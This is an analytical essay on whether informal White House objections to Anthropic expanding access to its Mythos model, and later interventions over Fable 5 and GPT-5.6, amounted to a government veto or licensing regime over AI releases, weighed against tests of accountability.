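Shakeel Hashim quoted Ball's phrase and broadly agreed with it in *Government control of AI has begun*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. He wrote that the White House had no specific authority to block a model's deployment and no thresholds for deciding when to do so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but that would have made its poor relationship with the White House worse.

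Ball's word "improvised" was clearly right, but "regime" was premature, because officials were known to have held back only one company's expansion of one model. That same week, OpenAI was giving defenders its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with no known objection. *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) reports that Ball took a job at OpenAI in June. The job gave him a stake in the subject, but he had coined the phrase about seven weeks earlier.

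Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, thought that keeping the 70 organizations out did little harm in itself, but he worried about the precedent. He argued that arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favor insiders and the well connected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who summarized Chilson's argument in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, added that such decisions leave room for corruption and make it impossible for companies to plan.

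The handling of foreign access gives Chilson some support. Japan, which had a promise from Treasury Secretary Bessent, got access about three months before the European Union, which had no such promise. The EU's own difficult talks with Anthropic were partly responsible for the delay, however. Nobody can check whether connections also mattered among American companies, because the names of the 70 are secret.

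Mowshowitz's term, prior restraint, comes from free-speech law, where it means a government stopping publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. He wrote that the White House had "ordered" Anthropic not to expand access, which is a stronger claim than the news reports made. He also thought Anthropic would have been unwise to test what would happen if it refused.

But Mowshowitz thought a formal system of review before release would be good, and perhaps already necessary, if it covered only the biggest models from the leading labs and was hard to abuse. The obvious place for it was CAISI, whose test results had so far carried no consequences, though he expected the government to handle it badly.

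*The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*, the newsletter that speculated about a call from the White House chief of staff, called the objection a "non-statutory veto" but noted that officials had issued no order. It also pointed out that even a real American veto would cover only companies within the government's reach. Six days before the reports about Mythos, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model called V4-Pro for anyone to download and run. V4-Pro was probably weaker than Mythos at hacking, but the US government could not control who used it.

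The White House spoke of balancing innovation and security, which Lowenkron and Anderson also reported, and Anthropic described "collaborative conversations." Both accounts fit the outcome, since the talks continued and Anthropic eventually added twice as many organizations as it had first proposed. But neither mentions that the White House's disagreement was enough to stop Anthropic's plan for five weeks.

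The companies may not have felt entirely free to refuse. In early May, sources at top AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House's plans for vetting models, and that the labs saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps". The sources were discussing future policy, not access for the 70 organizations, but Anthropic was one of the companies that officials had briefed.

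### The case for a quick informal check

The administration never defended the objection on the record, and no prominent commentator seems to have defended the way officials made it. Hashim came closest. He wrote that government intervention was "not necessarily a bad thing", because private companies should not decide alone how to deploy capabilities that matter to national security, but he called this one a very poor solution.

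There is a stronger case for the objection than the one Hashim made. In late April officials had no procedure for dealing with a model that could take over a simulated company network and that, according to a week-old report, outsiders had been using since launch day. The voluntary framework they later wrote was not due until 1 August, 94 days after the objection became public, and Anthropic could have added all 70 organizations long before then. Officials could also end a pause at any time, but nobody could take back an exploit that an intruder had already built. They were asking for fairly little, since existing members kept their access.

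Critics can answer that the administration was partly to blame for having no procedure. On his first day in office, Trump rescinded President Biden's AI order, which had asked developers to evaluate their models' safety and report on those with possible military uses. Hashim added that researchers had spent years proposing frameworks for this situation, and that Congress and the states had also failed to act. This is a fair criticism of the government's preparation, but it leaves open what officials should have done in April with the tools they had.

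A better objection is that an emergency excuses officials for not having rules ready, but not for going five weeks without explaining themselves. Within a day or two, they could have written a one-page letter giving a reason and a date for reviewing the decision. They could also have referred the question to CAISI, which already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in early May. Ball and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier had proposed using CAISI for a voluntary "kick the tires" period before release, and discussed the proposal on the podcast by Rozenshtein and colleagues.

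The defence therefore holds for the first week or two but weakens through May. The Journal reported on 7 May, in an account reposted by SarkariForms, that some administration officials and congressional aides already feared the White House was overreacting to Mythos and reversing its AI policy.

### What a veto requires

Officials have a veto over releases only if they can refuse a release before it happens and enforce that refusal against a company that wants to go ahead. A veto doesn't have to be written into law or be permanent. Britain's House of Lords, for example, can delay most bills for about a year but cannot block them permanently.

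Officials objected before Anthropic is known to have given any of the 70 access, so the timing is consistent with a veto. But the objection was closer to a veto over who could join a restricted program than over the release of a model, because about 50 organizations were already using Mythos and Anthropic had no plan at the time to offer it to the public.

It is also unclear whether the decision was final. The request to hold off could have been a refusal, or an opening position in talks that both sides expected to end in a larger program.

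Officials had no clear legal means of stopping the expansion, but they had several ways to penalize Anthropic for going ahead. In posts that Mowshowitz collected in early May, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman argued that the government might not need a statute to require reviews of models, because it could get much the same result by making cooperation a condition of selling to federal agencies. Samuel Roland replied that exclusion from the federal market did not seem a very effective threat, given what had happened with Anthropic. Tillipman answered that the other companies had accepted the government's terms and that Anthropic was the outlier.

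Tillipman was probably right about the industry, but Roland's point matters more to what happened in April. The Pentagon had already excluded Anthropic, and investors were discussing a valuation of more than $900 billion that week. Officials could still offer the company a way back into government work or start a new dispute. That gave them influence, but nobody knows whether it would have been enough to stop the expansion if the expansion had mattered more to Anthropic.

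The objection held for 34 days, but Anthropic is not known to have resisted it, so the episode does not show that the White House could have stopped the company from widening access. Anthropic may have had reasons to wait other than fear of retaliation, and outsiders could not have told from the delay which reasons applied.

Around the start of June, officials reportedly threatened export controls over one foreign organization's access to Mythos. This is the best indication of what they would have done, and because it also concerned who could use Mythos, it makes a threat in May more plausible. But that organization's alleged Chinese ties were a much more serious concern than an American utility joining Glasswing.

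How the block ended is just as ambiguous. If officials approved the June list, Anthropic expanded access with something close to their permission, which would support calling the objection a veto. If Anthropic added about 40 organizations that officials had never reviewed, officials had much less control.

On this evidence, the objection temporarily kept one company from expanding its customer list. Calling it an effective veto over that expansion is defensible if "effective" refers to the result and not to a proven power. It goes too far to call it a veto over AI releases in general, because as of early May nobody had seen officials stop a public launch or overrule a company that resisted.

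### What would have made the decision accountable

A government can use a real veto accountably, and can also press companies informally in ways nobody can check. For the decision to be accountable, officials would have had to publish their criteria, name the person who decided, give reasons, set a deadline and allow an appeal.

Ball's essay *Leviathan Waking*, from 16 June, draws most of these requirements from drug regulation, where the law lists the permitted grounds for refusal and the regulator must explain itself in writing and face appeals. He was not asking for a similar agency for AI, but he argued that such procedures protect companies from the impulses of politicians, who have little time for technical questions and may already dislike the company involved.

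Officials published no criteria for access in April, so an organization waiting for Mythos could not know whether it needed better security or American ownership, or only had to wait. Officials may have been developing a standard by May, as Japan's finance minister believed, but they did not publish one.

Nobody took responsibility for the April objection, and Sean Cairncross's leading role in it is only an inference from press reports. In July a House committee could question the Commerce official in charge of export controls about the June directive. Congress would have found it much harder to question someone about the April decision without knowing who had made it.

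Officials apparently told Anthropic in private that they were worried about security. The public heard an unexplained reference to security and a leaked concern about computing capacity. In mid-May, Mowshowitz wrote in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the computing "excuse" did not hold up, citing two new reports on Mythos and Anthropic's deal for the Colossus 1 data center. Outsiders could not test the security concern in the same way because nobody had told them what it was.

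Officials are not known to have set a deadline for reconsidering their objection. A promise to reconsider after two weeks would have helped the 70 organizations decide whether to wait for Mythos or start work with another model. Delay can also hurt the developer financially. In a June essay excerpted by Willison (2026), Ball argued that labs depend on the few months after a broad release to recoup their investments, before rivals catch up and profits shrink. That hardly applied to Mythos in April, since Anthropic was subsidizing a restricted program, but it would matter much more for a commercial launch. By June, Ball was himself about to join a company facing that problem.

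Anthropic had no formal way to appeal, though it could keep arguing its case to senior officials. A small developer would probably not have had that access. Chilson's warning about the well connected applies most directly to this difference in access, even though the administration distrusted Anthropic.

The April objection therefore fails all of these tests on the public record, though it deserves some credit for private reasons and informal access. Officials could reasonably have kept intelligence about attackers secret, but they had less excuse for withholding the name of the person in charge or the date of the next review, since neither would have helped an attacker.

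### How the May predictions turned out

Mowshowitz wrote in early May that the objection was "not going to be a one-off incident". *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* predicted at least two similar fights within 12 months, one about AI systems acting autonomously and one about biology. Chilson doubted reports that the White House would start vetting models before release.

Two more interventions followed within two months, so Mowshowitz was right. The newsletter correctly predicted the number, but neither dispute is known to have concerned autonomy or biology. It also wrongly predicted that the companies would decline to comment. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced what the government had done. Chilson was partly right, because the June executive order kept testing voluntary, but by early July officials had reportedly approved a major public launch.

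The later interventions meet different parts of the two tests:

| Test | June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Request to delay GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision before release | No; both models were already in use | Yes; OpenAI had planned an open launch |
| Power to make it stick | A legal duty, based on a new use of export controls | No known legal order, but Commerce had acted against Anthropic two weeks earlier |
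| Refusal that held | 18 days, over Anthropic's objections | 12 days, with OpenAI's reluctant cooperation |
| Published criteria | None | None |
| Named decision-maker | Commerce Secretary Lutnick | None |
| Reasons | Legal grounds in the letter, but no details of the security concern | None published by the government |
| Deadline | None known | None known |
| Appeal | Very limited court review | None known |

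The June directive was the strongest use of power, but it recalled models that were already in use. The GPT-5.6 request is closer to what most people would call a veto over a release, because officials asked a company to hold back a new product and the broad launch waited until they approved it.

Lutnick's signature made the directive somewhat more accountable than the April objection, but the reasons remained unclear even when he relaxed the controls. According to Habtoor Research, he credited Anthropic in a letter of 26 June with "significant progress" on risks he did not specify. After Fable 5 returned, Mowshowitz wrote in *Fable 6 The Return of the King* that a developer now probably needed agreement from several offices, starting with Commerce and the Pentagon.

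Mowshowitz had also warned in May that improvised controls would give customers a reason not to depend on American models. In mid-June, Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that some foreign governments were having doubts about depending on them. They were reacting to the directive, which had cut off foreign users directly, rather than to the much quieter April objection.

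These events could suggest that officials already had a veto in April and used it more openly in June. Anthropic had seen in February how harshly the administration could punish a refusal. In June, Commerce sent its letter about a day after Amazon's warning, so at least some officials were willing to act quickly when they thought the danger was serious. This makes it more likely that Anthropic would have faced consequences for ignoring them in April.

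But the events that led to the June directive are also the best evidence against treating the April objection as a full veto. Anthropic reportedly refused the informal request to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and the model stayed available until Commerce sent its letter. So even in June, an informal request was not enough to stop a company determined to resist.

The White House did not seem to have a settled plan to control releases. A few days after Trump postponed his order in May, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that voluntary testing was the "ceiling" of the administration's policy on frontier models. They noted that other officials had not known about David Sacks's call to the president on the morning of the planned signing. A divided White House could still block one expansion, but this does not look like a working system for controlling releases.

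The most convincing reading is that the April objection set a precedent and the government gained a practical veto in June. After the directive, any company that received an informal request knew that a legal order might follow within hours. In April, Anthropic had reason to fear retaliation, but it had not seen the government take away a model because its developer had refused a request. The June events make the April objection look more forceful than it could have looked at the time.

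### The Center for American Progress and the best reply

In August, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argued that the steps together amounted to a licensing regime, although no single step had created one. He wrote that Trump was now determining what standards frontier models had to meet, who could have them early and when the public could use them. Congress had not explicitly authorized any of this.

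Conner worried especially about abuse that nobody could detect, and gave two hypothetical examples. Under secret rules, the government could treat the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's in which his family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened.

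He accepted that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done something similar. He suggested that Congress might need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. That would supply much of what was missing in April, but it would also strengthen the government's power to block a model.

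Writers with very different politics reached similar conclusions. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, published by the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2026) also saw "an ad hoc licensing regime" emerging. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) warned that the government would probably use a system of prior approval to punish companies it disliked. The criticism is therefore not simply partisan, but these writers were interpreting the same few events, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

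The best reply to calling the objection a veto is that no American developer legally needed a license. The executive order Trump signed in June explicitly did not authorize a licensing requirement. *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), published by the International Center for Law & Economics the day he signed it, reported that the center's scholar Kristian Stout approved of that decision and of keeping reviews voluntary. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett had suggested licensing modeled on drug approval, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS concluded that AI developers, not the government, were driving both the technology and the policy debate.

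On this view, the June directive was more like a product recall. Officials learned of a specific weakness, acted under an existing statute and lifted the controls after Anthropic added a safeguard. OpenAI then accepted a short delay. None of this meant that every new model needed approval.

A defender of the administration could also cite Frazier and Rozenshtein, who thought a settled voluntary process was worth its drawbacks. Without one, they argued, officials would still get involved in releases, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. They quoted Ball's description of that alternative as "opaque and essentially lawless", which fits the events of April fairly well. By this reasoning, the June order was an attempt to fix the problem Conner described.

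The reply is persuasive against Conner's broadest claim, that Trump had taken control of frontier releases, because Conner's evidence came mainly from two companies over a few weeks. The reply is much weaker on GPT-5.6, where officials restricted a launch without publicly identifying any defect to fix. Stout and CSIS were also assessing the order before Commerce used export controls, and even then Stout warned that classified tests and federal decisions about which models they covered could become de facto gatekeeping. Ball, who had read the order as de facto licensing when it came out, wrote after the directive that developers needed "an explicit green light" in practice.

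Even a voluntary process can delay releases if the government lacks the staff to run it. Frazier and Rozenshtein cited Chilson's observation that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would have about six models to examine at once if each review took the full 90 days allowed by the May draft, or about two if each took the full 30 days allowed by the final order. Officials kept the completed framework secret, so outsiders cannot tell how it handles a backlog or a disagreement.

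Conner's argument is strongest for the last days of June and early July, when OpenAI was waiting for approval and Anthropic had just regained Fable 5. It is less useful for judging what happened in April. Conner wrote that no single step created a licensing regime. If that is right, the objection to the 70 organizations did not create one by itself.
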